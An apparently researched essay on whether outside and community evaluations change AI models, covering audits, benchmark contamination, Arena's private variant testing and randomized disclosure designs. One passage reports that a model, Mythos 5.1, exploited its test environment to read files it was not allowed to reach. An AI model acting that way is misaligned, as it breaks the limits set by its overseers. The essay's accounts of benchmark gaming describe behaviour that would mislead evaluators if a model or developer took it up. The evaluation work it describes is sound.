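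A model's weakness in a minority language may fit neither route. A developer gains little from publishing an Assamese score if few customers look for it, and can hide a bad score in an average over many languages. A security team usually won't treat clumsy or poorly informed answers in Assamese as a vulnerability. In the third quarter of 2025, release reports averaged only 0.82 out of 3 on differences in performance between groups of people, the category closest to this problem.

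Regional developers have different incentives. AI Singapore builds its SEA-LION models for the languages of Southeast Asia, and the Indonesian company GoTo adapted one into a customer-service assistant that works in Javanese, Sundanese and Indonesian. A weakness in Javanese directly affects GoTo's customers. AI Singapore also works with the teams behind Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, so a local group's finding could in principle reach a regional developer and then a much larger one. Linåker and colleagues describe these partnerships but don't report whether any particular finding was passed on this way.

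A community can improve its chances by matching the route to the finding. It could report the home-remedy answers as a safety flaw, with the failure rate and a doctor's account of the danger. For the payment services, it might do better to publish a small benchmark with scores for all the leading chatbots, because a company that is behind its rivals in Bengali has a commercial reason to catch up.

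### A public register of findings

The most important missing figure is the share of outside findings that developers acknowledge, reproduce and fix. If communities send 200 findings and developers acknowledge 120, reproduce 60 of those and fix 24, the overall share is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 12%.

The separate shares would show where findings stop making progress. If developers rarely acknowledge reports, communities need better channels. If developers acknowledge reports but can't reproduce the failures, the reports need more detail. If they reproduce many failures but fix few, they either lack a reason to act or don't know how to fix them, so a better form won't help much.

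Existing records can't supply these figures. Developers are more likely to announce the cases where they fixed something. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy of reports, which protects people who file sensitive ones but makes it impossible to see what happened next. *Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel and colleagues, shows that large-scale, continuous public monitoring is possible. Their tool covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks and separates developers' own results from other people's. The tool could help count the outside benchmarks that developers report, but a published score doesn't show whether the developer changed anything because of it.

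A public register could track each finding from the start. Communities would enter a finding before sending it to a developer, because if they waited for a reply, they might enter only their successes. Each entry would give the date, the exact model, the kind of failure, the failure rate, the number of prompts and the recipients. For dangerous failures, the public would see only a general description until the developer had time to respond.

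An independent team would immediately try to reproduce the failure, because developers sometimes withdraw old versions of their models. If a developer had not replied after 90 days, the register would list the finding as unacknowledged. When the developer released a new version, the team would test it on fresh prompts of the same kind, because the developer could have corrected the answers to the original prompts without fixing the general problem. If the failure rate fell from 30 out of 200 prompts to 8 out of 200, the drop would be 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5.6, so the improvement would probably be real.

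Most of this would work without developers' cooperation. The community would know whether it had received a reply, and the independent team could test any publicly available model. Developers would still need to say whether they had reproduced the failure, whether they had run an outside benchmark privately and whether a finding had led to a particular change. Unless they disclosed the last of these, a "fixed" label would mean only that the failure had become rarer, since new models often improve for other reasons.

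With 400 findings, the margin of error on each share of the total would be at most about five percentage points. Researchers could also use the register to test whether commercial incentives explain what developers fix. Communities could report failures that occur at about the same rate in two languages, one with many paying users and one with few, such as Hindi and Assamese. If developers fixed the Hindi failures much more often, severity couldn't explain the difference. But a model might be harder to repair in Assamese, which has less training text, so researchers should also compare how often developers acknowledge the reports in each language, since a reply takes the same effort in both.

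## Is there evidence that models improve because of outside evaluations?

Models improve whether or not a community tests them, so a higher score after a test comes out is weak evidence that the test caused the improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU. Compared with the previous model, Sonnet 4.5, accuracy rose from 73.2% to 80.3% in Yoruba but fell from 77.9% to 76.7% in Igbo. If groups had published tests in both languages between the two releases, the Yoruba group might have wrongly credited its test with the seven-point gain, and the Igbo group might have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had ignored its work.

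Collections of individual failures can be even more misleading. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. A community runs the test once and sends the developer the 30 or so wrong answers. If it later asks those 30 questions again, it should expect about 21 right answers even if the developer has changed nothing. To avoid mistaking this for improvement, the community would have to retest on new questions or on all 100.

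To credit a test with an improvement, researchers also need to estimate what would have happened without the test. They usually do this by looking at something similar that nobody tested, such as another company, language or subject.

### Three face-analysis companies named, two not

The closest thing to a natural experiment comes from *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), which studied software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. It did not cover chatbots. An earlier audit, Gender Shades, had tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) in May 2017. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. The auditors sent each company the findings in December 2017 without naming the other two, then named all three publicly in February 2018.

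In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini retested the three products on the same photographs. They added two companies, Amazon and a smaller firm called Kairos.

| Company | Named in 2018? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between worst and best group, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
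| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

Several details suggest that the audit contributed to these changes. IBM released a new version 66 days after the auditors contacted it, and the other two companies followed after about 190 days. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their updates. The companies also improved most where the audit had found the biggest problem. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 points, while those for lighter-skinned men fell by at most 0.3 points. That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the products had made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men before the audit. None of the companies had the auditors' photographs during this period, so they could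 not have trained on them.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is less convincing. Nobody had tested them in 2017, so we don't know how much their error rates changed. Their 2018 rates resembled those of the named companies before the audit, which is consistent with no change. But Amazon's rate, for example, could also have fallen from 20% or risen from 5%.

The five companies also differed in ways unrelated to being named. The original auditors chose products partly for their market share. The second test included Amazon because police were using its face recognition, and Kairos because it had publicly responded to the first audit. Kairos knew about the findings too, so it is a poor example of a company that the audit didn't reach.

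Even if the three named companies had been chosen at random, the sample of five would have been small. If naming had no effect, those three would still have had the lowest error rates one time in ten.

The measured improvement depends on who runs the test. IBM tested its updated product on its own version of the benchmark and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini's test gave 16.97%, almost five times as high. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, while the auditors counted every answer. A community that relies on a developer's account of a fix could likewise see a lower error rate than its own test would show.

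Gender Shades also had advantages that a test of medical advice lacks. Everyone could agree on what counted as an error, and the companies could respond by training on more varied faces. The auditors named several competitors at once, so a company that did nothing risked looking worse than its rivals. But the search for more varied faces also did harm. IBM built a collection from photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, without the consent of the people in them.

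### Better Indian languages, then community evaluations

Anthropic's work on Indian languages shows how easily someone could credit outside evaluations for improvements that had another cause. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that improvements in Hindi and nearly a dozen other languages were on the way. In February 2026, it said its models had improved because of an effort, begun six months earlier, to collect better training data in ten Indian languages. In the same announcement, it described evaluations it was building with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project. These would test practical tasks in fields such as farming and law, with help from Indian non-profits including Digital Green and Adalat AI.

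The evaluations were still unfinished when Anthropic reported the gains, so they can't have caused them. Samiksha's pilot is a slightly more plausible cause, because it ran from June to August 2025, around the time the data effort began. But Anthropic doesn't mention the pilot as a reason for the effort.

Most of the improvement in Indian languages also appeared in English. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 on MILU, an exam in English and ten Indian languages from the research group AI4Bharat. Sonnet 4.6 scored higher in every language. Its average over the ten Indian languages rose by 2.0 points, to 89.4%, while its English score rose by 1.6 points, so only about 0.4 points of the improvement was specific to Indian languages.

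MILU also allows an unplanned comparison, because Anthropic's list of languages for the data effort included nine of the exam's ten Indian languages but left out Odia. Scores rose 2.1 points in Odia and an average of 2.0 points in the nine listed languages. If the new data had given the listed languages a large advantage on this exam, Odia scores should have risen less.

The data may still have been useful. Odia is closely related to Bengali, so better Bengali data may have helped with Odia as well. Models already score close to 90% on the exam, which leaves little room for improvement, and the new data may have improved fluency more than exam answers. One language is also too few to measure an effect of a point or so.

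The two models also ran with different reasoning settings. Sonnet 4.6 could reason for as long as its highest setting allowed, while Sonnet 4.5 had a fixed limit. On the multilingual version of MMLU, Sonnet 4.6 scored about seven points lower with its reasoning switched off, so these settings can change a score by more than the whole gain on MILU. Subtracting the English gain corrects for this difference only if extra reasoning helps as much in English as in Tamil.

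In January 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project planned to launch "benchmarks with Anthropic" at the February AI summit in New Delhi. Anthropic wrote in February that it intended to make the new evaluations public, but by early December it does not seem to have released them. The Samiksha benchmark by Bhat and colleagues is public, but it is a separate project with Microsoft.

The section on languages in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, also omits the new evaluations and reports only MILU and the multilingual version of MMLU. Fable 5.1 scored 93.0% on MILU, compared with 92.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5. Anthropic said the community evaluations would inform its future models, so it may be using them privately, but outsiders can't yet see any effect.

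The Collective Intelligence Project has also reported "signals from AI labs" that the Samiksha approach is useful. It has not published a comparison of any model before and after a company used one of its evaluations to support either this report or its earlier claim that it influenced model tuning.

### What testing before release can show

Pre-release tests by government institutes have led developers to fix faults, and the effect of these tests is much easier to separate from other causes. If an institute finds a way around a model's safeguards, the developer can change the safeguards and ask the institute to try again on the same model a few days later. If the attack then fails, general progress in AI is unlikely to be the reason.

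According to Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, outside evaluators test several versions of the model, including some that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic uses their findings when assessing the most serious risks and deciding whether to launch. One outside partner saw Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users, exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and disclosed it.

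Communities rarely get this kind of access. Most outside assessments rely on public information and released products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Developers that share more usually do so under separate contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Outsiders therefore have difficulty checking how much difference a fix made, even when they know about it.

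A community that tests only released models has to compare one generation with the next, and any improvement may be due to the many other changes made in between. The topics it tests may also fall outside the risks that developers ask outsiders to test. An institute that finds a way to make a model help with a biological weapon can delay a launch, but a community that finds poor farming advice in Kannada is unlikely to have the same effect.

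A clean comparison is also possible without early access. A developer could run a community's test on two internal versions of a model that differ in only one respect, such as extra training data on Indian health services. If it published both scores, the community would learn what that change had achieved, and the developer would have to disclose little else.

### Wrong answers about voting

Some outside tests get quick replies from companies. In October 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections, a non-profit called Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that about 14% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and about 6% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or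 outdated information in about one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four, and ChatGPT in one in ten. For example, when asked how to vote in a Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections and was continuing to test them. In the published statement, it didn't say when it made the changes, how much they helped or whether the non-profit's findings prompted them. Companies also had other reasons to work on the problem that autumn. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published election policies in the months before the October results.

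Anthropic questioned the test because the non-profit had done part of it through the developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The non-profit answered that it had separately compared Claude's replies through the interface and the website and found them similar. Encarnación and colleagues' comparison gives the non-profit some support, because accuracy through the two routes never differed by more than four points. But they tested an OpenAI model on general questions, and a company could add a safeguard to its website specifically for elections.

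In early 2024, election officials and AI researchers met at Columbia University to question five models through their developer interfaces. They rated more than half of the answers as inaccurate and 40% as harmful, according to AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024). Anthropic promised to introduce within weeks a new way to give voters accurate information, saying it didn't retrain its model often enough to keep up with specific elections. OpenAI said it would keep adapting its approach but gave no details.

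The two groups asked different questions, tested different products and had different people judge the answers, so the difference between "more than half" in 2024 and 14% in 2026 is not reliable evidence of progress. Nor is Claude's one in three reliable evidence that Anthropic's promise failed. A test through the developer interface would also miss Anthropic's remedy if the company added it to the website instead of the model.

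The non-profit could have learned more by asking the same questions again after Microsoft's changes. If Copilot's error rate had fallen from 25% to 10% while the other six chatbots' rates stayed the same, a change at Microsoft would probably explain the drop, though it still wouldn't be clear that the test had caused that change. But NPR published its article on 2 November, the day before the election. Any fix it prompted could have helped voters for only one day, and by the next federal election both the deadlines and the models will be different.

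### Disclosing a random half of the tests

None of these cases shows how models would have done if nobody had told the developers about the failures. A community could find out by choosing some of its tests at random and telling developers only about those. A public register of flaw reports could track many more findings, but without random selection it couldn't separate the effect of reporting them from general progress.

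Suppose several local organisations write 100 test questions on each of 100 topics, such as vaccination, crop insurance or tenants' rights, with answers that people can check. At Samiksha's rate, writing all 10,000 would cost Rs. 100,000, or about $1,200, not counting coordination and checking. Once the questions are complete, a researcher picks 50 topics at random to show developers. If the topics were picked earlier, the writers could be tempted to take more care over them.

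For each of the 50 chosen topics, the organisations send every major developer half of the questions, the correct answers, the model's failures and an explanation of why they matter. They keep the other half secret and use only those questions for the measurement, because a developer could train on the ones it has received. For the remaining 50 topics, developers receive nothing, not even the topic names.

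Keeping these topics secret takes planning, because anyone who puts a question to a closed model also sends it to the company that runs it. The organisations should therefore hold back the secret questions until the next model comes out, then put them to the old and new models on the same day. If a developer is about to withdraw the old model, the organisations would have to test it earlier and ask the company not to keep the questions. With open models, the organisations can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the old model.

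Let D₀ and D₁ be the average scores of the old and new models on the disclosed topics, and W₀ and W₁ their scores on the withheld topics. The estimated effect of disclosure is

(D₁ − D₀) − (W₁ − W₀).

Researchers call this a difference-in-differences. The second bracket estimates how much the model would have improved anyway, and the formula subtracts it from the improvement on the disclosed topics. Here is an example with invented numbers:

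| Topics | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 disclosed | 52% | 68% | 16 points |
| 50 withheld | 53% | 64% | 11 points |

The effect is 16 − 11 = 5 points. A community that had disclosed everything and compared only the two models would have attributed all 16 points to its own work.

The margin of error depends mainly on how much the gains vary from topic to topic. If they have a standard deviation of s, and there are T topics in total, the 95% margin is

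1.96 × 2s / √T.

If s is 10 points and there are 100 topics, the margin is 3.9 points, so the 5-point effect in the invented example would probably be real. With 40 topics, the margin would be 6.2 points, and the same result could easily be luck. An s of 10 points is plausible. It would result if the true gains had a standard deviation of 8 points and if, on each topic's 50 secret questions, the new model corrected eight of the old model's mistakes and made two new ones.

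An ethical objection to withholding tests is that people might suffer from faults the organisations could have reported. Waiting until the end of the study to put the secret questions to the model reduces this problem, since nobody knows before then how it answers them. Question writers should still report any dangerous failure they already know about and remove that topic from the lottery. After the study, the organisations can disclose the withheld topics too.

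The lottery could also test whether publicity matters. Gender Shades combined private notice with public embarrassment, so its results can't show which of them led the companies to act. With 150 topics, researchers could report 50 to the companies privately, publish 50 with every company's score, and withhold 50. Publishing would also reach companies that ignore private messages.

### When a fix reaches the withheld topics

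Developers may fix more than the organisations tell them about. A company that learns that its model handles vaccination questions in Kannada badly might collect more Kannada text of every kind. The model would then also improve on the withheld topic of tenants' rights in Kannada, and the formula would subtract that improvement as if it would have happened anyway.

In the invented example, suppose the withheld topics would have gained only 8 points without any disclosure, and disclosure indirectly added the other 3 of their 11. The real benefit to the disclosed topics was then 16 − 8 = 8 points, but the formula gives 16 − 11 = 5. If a developer's fix helped every topic equally, the formula would give zero even for a very successful test.

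The formula could instead exaggerate the benefit. A developer with a small team for Indian languages might move people from other work to the disclosed topics, and the withheld topics would then improve less than they otherwise would have.

Researchers could detect both effects if they held the lottery in two stages. With organisations in 12 languages, they would first draw six languages in which to disclose anything, then draw half of the topics within each of those. The other six languages would show what happens without any disclosure. In the invented example, scores would rise by 8 points in those languages and by 11 points on the withheld topics in the first six, so the indirect benefit would be 3 points. With only 12 languages, this estimate would be much less precise than the main one. Better Kannada data might also raise scores in a related language without disclosure, such as Telugu,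 which would again hide some of the benefit.

### Few developers and few releases

Testing a hundred topics can make the result look more certain than it is. If one engineer at a company happens to read the findings and acts on them, the model may improve on all 50 disclosed topics at once. The margin of 3.9 points covers chance differences between topics in that release, but not the chance that nobody at another company, or at the same company a year later, would take an interest.

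Only more developers can reduce that uncertainty, and few companies train leading models. If disclosure had no effect, each developer would be about as likely to show a positive estimate as a negative one. Three developers would all have positive estimates one time in eight, and five would one time in 32. By this simple count, the study would need at least five developers, all with positive results, before luck became an unlikely explanation. Adding a second release from each company would help less than adding five new companies, because the same people and priorities would probably shape both releases.

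The first release after disclosure may also come too soon to show an effect. Anthropic's training data for Sonnet 4.6 included public web pages only up to May 2025, nine months before the model came out. A finding disclosed that autumn could have influenced the later stages of training, but not which web pages Anthropic collected. The gap can be shorter. For example, Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026 with knowledge up to June. Researchers should therefore measure at least two releases after disclosure, which means keeping the withheld topics secret for longer and using a different subset of the secret questions each time.

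Developers who knew about the experiment might also give the disclosed topics special attention to look responsive. The organisations could reduce this risk by depositing the plan and the lottery result with an independent archive and revealing them only at the end. The disclosed tests would then look to developers like any other outside findings.

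## Does a better score mean a better model for the community?

A developer can raise its score on a community's test without making its chatbot more useful to the people who wrote the test. One way this happens is contamination, when the test's questions and answers end up in the model's training data. If a model can really answer a share p of the questions, and has memorised a share c of the test, its score is

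c + (1 − c)p.

If a model can answer 60% of a test's questions on its own and has memorized the answers to a random 25% of them, it scores 70%. The community sees a gain of ten points, but anyone whose question isn't on the test gets the same help as before. Developers may not intend this, because they collect much of their training text from the web, where many tests are public. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites audits that found more than 45% overlap between training data and question-answering benchmarks. It also cites a test in which GPT-4, now an old model, worked out hidden MMLU answers 57% of the time.

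A developer can also train on new questions that resemble the test. This is harder to judge, because some of that training helps users. A model trained on thousands of Kannada questions about pregnancy has probably learned something about pregnancy, but it may only have learned which phrases score well on the rubric.

Selective reporting raises the published score without changing the model. A developer can test many versions and publish the best result, or report only the tests its model did well on.

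### One drawing out of 48

The programmer Simon Willison, who built smevals, asks new models to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a picture written as code, so a language model can draw one by writing text. The joke became so well known that readers kept asking whether developers train for it. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) answered that developers who did so would get caught, because he would ask any model that drew an excellent pelican to draw other creatures on other vehicles. An OpenAI employee had also denied that the company trained for such drawings.

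Castillo (July 2026) carried out that check properly in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*. He combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts and gave each prompt three times to seven models from different developers, producing 1,008 drawings. An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated each drawing's animal, vehicle and action from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

A high score for the pelican on the bicycle would prove little, because a developer's model might be good at pelicans, at bicycles or at drawing in general. To isolate the famous combination, let S be a model's average score for a group of drawings. Its special advantage on that combination is

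S(pelican, bicycle) − S(pelican, other vehicles) − S(other animals, bicycle) + S(other animals, other vehicles).

Suppose these four averages are 3.6, 3.4, 3.3 and 3.5. The model's pelicans and bicycles are each slightly worse than its other drawings, so we would expect the combination to score 3.4 + 3.3 − 3.5 = 3.2. It scored 3.6, an advantage of 0.4. Some of that advantage might arise because the two shapes fit together well, so we then subtract the average advantage across all the models. If that average is 0.1, the model has an unexplained advantage of 0.3 points. Castillo made all these comparisons at once with a regression.

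Castillo found no sign that the pelican on a bicycle got special treatment. The largest advantage on that combination was 0.35 points, for GLM-5.2, and chance could easily explain it. He ran 21 comparisons, three for each developer. Only one passed the usual 5% threshold (Gemini 3.5 Flash on bicycles), and about one in 21 should pass by chance. Before any adjustment for difficulty, pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 combinations. All 21 drawings of a pelican on a bicycle faced right, but so did 20 of the 21 drawings of a pelican on a scooter, so the direction is weak evidence of memorisation.

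Willison (2026) praised the study and admitted that his own spot checks had been much less thorough. But the study's margins of error were about 0.6 points either way, so it would have missed a modest boost. Castillo relied on one AI judge and didn't check whether it would give the same ratings twice. The regression also compares each developer with the average of the seven, so if all seven had trained on the prompt to the same extent, it would have counted their shared advantage as part of the combination's natural difficulty. The low raw rankings make this unlikely but don't rule it out, since the pelican on a bicycle might have come last without training.

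The design also can't detect a developer that trains on drawings of animals and vehicles in general, because all 48 scores would rise together. Castillo notes that Google openly works on SVG drawing. Such training would mislead anyone who uses the pelican as a quick guide to a model's general intelligence, though it wouldn't bother someone who just wants good drawings.

Most communities are in the second position. If a charity publishes a test of vaccination advice in Kannada and a developer responds by improving health advice in every Indian language, the charity should be pleased. To see where scores rose, it could adapt Castillo's grid, replacing animals with subjects and vehicles with languages, for roughly the $80 he spent plus the cost of writing the questions. If scores rose only on Kannada vaccination questions, the developer might have memorised the test or might have improved the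 advice exactly as the charity asked. To tell which, the charity needs new questions on the same subject that the developer hasn't seen.

### What 82 million votes reward

Arena, the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, gets new questions every day and hides the models' names from voters. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became by far the largest community evaluation. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors in *$100M in eight months* (June 2026). The votes outnumber the human assessments in Samiksha's expanded round by about 550 to 1.

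Developers pay attention to it too. They test unreleased models on Arena under false names, and LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 such tests when the site had only about three million votes. In September 2025 LMArena started selling detailed evaluations. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the customers that use its results to improve their models. According to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), the paid service was bringing in $100 million a year by June, and in October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion.

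Arena is huge and developers act on it, so it has achieved much of what supporters of community-led evaluation hope for. Whether its scores track what users need is a separate question that became urgent in April 2025, when Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that the model was "customized" to appeal to human preference. Arena then added the publicly available version separately.

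Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of the site's contests. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in one month before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten over three months. Academic laboratories had tested none. Developers could see the results and publish only the version that did best. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

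LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this account. The company said that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It also said it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models in 2025.

The two sides also disagreed about how much a developer gains by choosing its best variant. Arena turns votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by d points should win a share

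1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their contests, leaving ties aside, so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. If variants' scores spread around their average with a standard deviation of σ, the best of 10 will on average be 1.54σ above it, the best of 20 will be 1.87σ above, and the best of 50 will be 2.25σ above.

| Estimate | Gain from choosing the best | Implied σ | Share of votes against an average variant |
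|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, 10 variants | About 100 points | 65 points | 64% |
| Singh and colleagues, 20 variants | About 50 points | 27 points | 57% |
| LMArena, 50 variants with 3,000 votes | About 11 points | 5 points | 52% |

The first two figures come from different passages of the same paper and are inconsistent. LMArena fairly objected that Singh and colleagues chose the spread for their simulation arbitrarily. But the low estimate includes only the effect of luck. If 50 equally good variants each get 3,000 votes, the one with the highest score will look better than it is, and its advantage will disappear as new votes come in.

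Voters can also really prefer one variant to another, and fresh votes won't remove that difference. LMArena regards the difference as a real improvement and argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That argument holds if Arena's voters want the same things as other users. Singh and colleagues suspect that the voters include many software developers, who pose a lot of mathematics problems and puzzles. People in Assam with questions about land disputes probably cast few of the votes.

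To measure the effect of luck, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the gap was ordinary noise because the margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but a developer allowed to keep the higher of two scores still benefits from the noise. With margins of about 21 points, doing so with two copies of the same model would add about six points on average.

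Singh and colleagues also tested whether developers can train a model to do well on Arena. They trained three copies of a small model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena's contests. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a model from Meta. Their MMLU scores changed little, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

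LMArena pointed out that an AI judge scored ArenaHard, so the experiment can't establish with certainty how people would vote. The flat MMLU scores are also weaker evidence than they look, because a multiple-choice exam can't measure whether a model explains things more clearly. The experiment shows that a model can improve a lot on one kind of test without improving on another, but not how much of any company's Arena score comes from such training.

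The bigger developers also had more material to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Although users can ask anything, about a fifth of the prompts in a sample of nearly 200,000 were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 came up again word for word in January. A developer with one month's prompts therefore already has some of the prompts that will be used to test its models the next month.

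Arena has since changed some of its rules. They are set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no withdrawals | Arena sends results for unreleased models privately to the developer, who can withdraw a model during the test |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers can test several variants, within the system's capacity |
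| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quotas |
| Choose contests to reduce uncertainty in the rankings | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

When a developer releases a model it has tested privately, Arena now marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which deals with lucky scores. Developers that publish an early score on Arena must also confirm in writing that they will release the same model, which addresses the Llama 4 problem. Neither rule prevents a developer from selecting or training a model for the tastes of Arena's voters, and Arena gives developers conversations from private tests to help them improve their models.

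Arena has started to measure more than preference. In October 2026 it added a ranking for what it calls alignment, which covers unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. These categories are closer to written criteria than a vote is, and a voter who sees only a confident final answer could easily miss some of these failures.

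### Safety scores that follow general ability

A score can also rise because a model really has improved, but at something that has little to do with what the test is meant to measure. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether benchmarks presented as tests of safety mostly measured general capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and found the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This number accounted for 71% of the variation in the results, so they used it as each model's capability score. Then they calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

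Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely matched models' general capability. They classed Arena as a test of alignment with human preferences, and its correlation with capability was 0.62. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which uses an AI judge. By comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. A company could therefore raise these scores by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety.

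These figures are from early 2024. The models included Llama-3 70B and a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters, a range wide enough to make almost any two tests correlate. Applying the figures to today's leading models would require repeating the calculation.

The calculation would still be useful to a community. A high correlation wouldn't make its test worthless, since a more capable model may well give better advice about tenancy law. But the community would learn little from the test that it couldn't learn from a general leaderboard, and it couldn't treat a rising score as evidence that developers had listened. A low correlation wouldn't prove that the test is good, since a test marked at random would also have one.

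### Keeping questions secret until they retire

The obvious remedy for memorisation is to keep the questions secret, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them. Wohnig and colleagues designed PeerBench, a community-run platform that works roughly like an examination board, to avoid this problem. It has a working prototype.

A contributor writes a test and its scoring program and registers a digital fingerprint of both, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single question. The contributor then puts the questions to every registered model. At least three reviewers see small random portions of the test, in a form they can't copy, and rate its quality from −1 to 2. When newer tests replace this test, the platform publishes the questions, the models' answers, the scores and the reviews. Anyone can then check the fingerprint and look for mistakes, and the platform never uses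 those questions to score models again.

A model's overall score is an average over tests, and the weight of each test is

the larger of 0 and 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, ρ/100),

where q is the reviewers' average rating and ρ is the contributor's reputation. This formula could work against local groups. A decent test (q = 1) from a contributor with no reputation gets a weight of 0.7. A test that reviewers rated 0 still gets 0.6 if its author has a reputation of 200. Contributors build up reputation through earlier tests, but they also get bonuses for things like a university email address or a Google Scholar profile, which few midwives have.

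Reviewers gain reputation by agreeing with other reviewers. That should discourage careless or dishonest ratings, but it also penalises the one person who knows that a question about Nagaland is wrong. Wohnig and colleagues say the weights are open to discussion. A community could instead require at least one reviewer from the place the test is about.

The fairest way to compare models is to give them all the same unseen questions on the same day and then discard the questions. But developers would have to wait for the next test, contributors would have to keep writing new questions, and scores from different dates would be hard to compare. PeerBench's prototype therefore scores new models immediately, on questions that earlier models have already answered. A company whose older model was tested could have kept the questions and trained its next model on them. Wohnig and colleagues treat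 a new model's first score as provisional until all those questions have been retired.

Keeping questions secret does little to prevent selective reporting, because a developer could still enter several variants of a model and advertise only the best. Publishing every score, as Singh and colleagues want for Arena, would stop that but wouldn't prevent memorisation. Castillo's approach of varying a known question takes less work than either and works even after a test becomes famous, but it can only detect special treatment after the fact. A community that expects developers to take its test seriously probably needs both secret questions and a complete record of scores.

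### When private questions widen the gap

Secret questions can also make a test less accurate if they measure something slightly different from the public ones. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explored this in a computer simulation. Six imaginary developers competed for 51 groups of users over 40 rounds, each representing a month. Language models played the developers' strategy teams, the regulator and the funders, while fixed rules determined users' behavior.

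Each developer's model had six abilities, such as reasoning, knowledge and coding, and a benchmark's score was a weighted sum of them. Users' satisfaction depended on the same abilities, weighted by what they needed. The researchers measured the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the users whose needs the benchmark matched best. When they replaced public benchmarks with private ones, the gap narrowed on ten of the 13 benchmarks. In all ten runs, it widened on the other three, which tested clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions.

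The private versions of the benchmarks gave the abilities somewhat different weights from the public versions. Suppose a public clinical test gives knowledge a weight of 0.65 and reasoning 0.35, and a model has 0.50 for knowledge and 0.70 for reasoning. Its score is

0.65 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.70 = 0.57.

If the private questions weight the two equally, the same model scores 0.60, three points higher, even though patients get the same advice as before. In the simulation, developers had put more effort into reasoning because most benchmarks rewarded it, so private clinical questions weighted towards reasoning inflated their scores. In a control condition with private questions but unchanged weights, no benchmark's scores shifted consistently in either direction.

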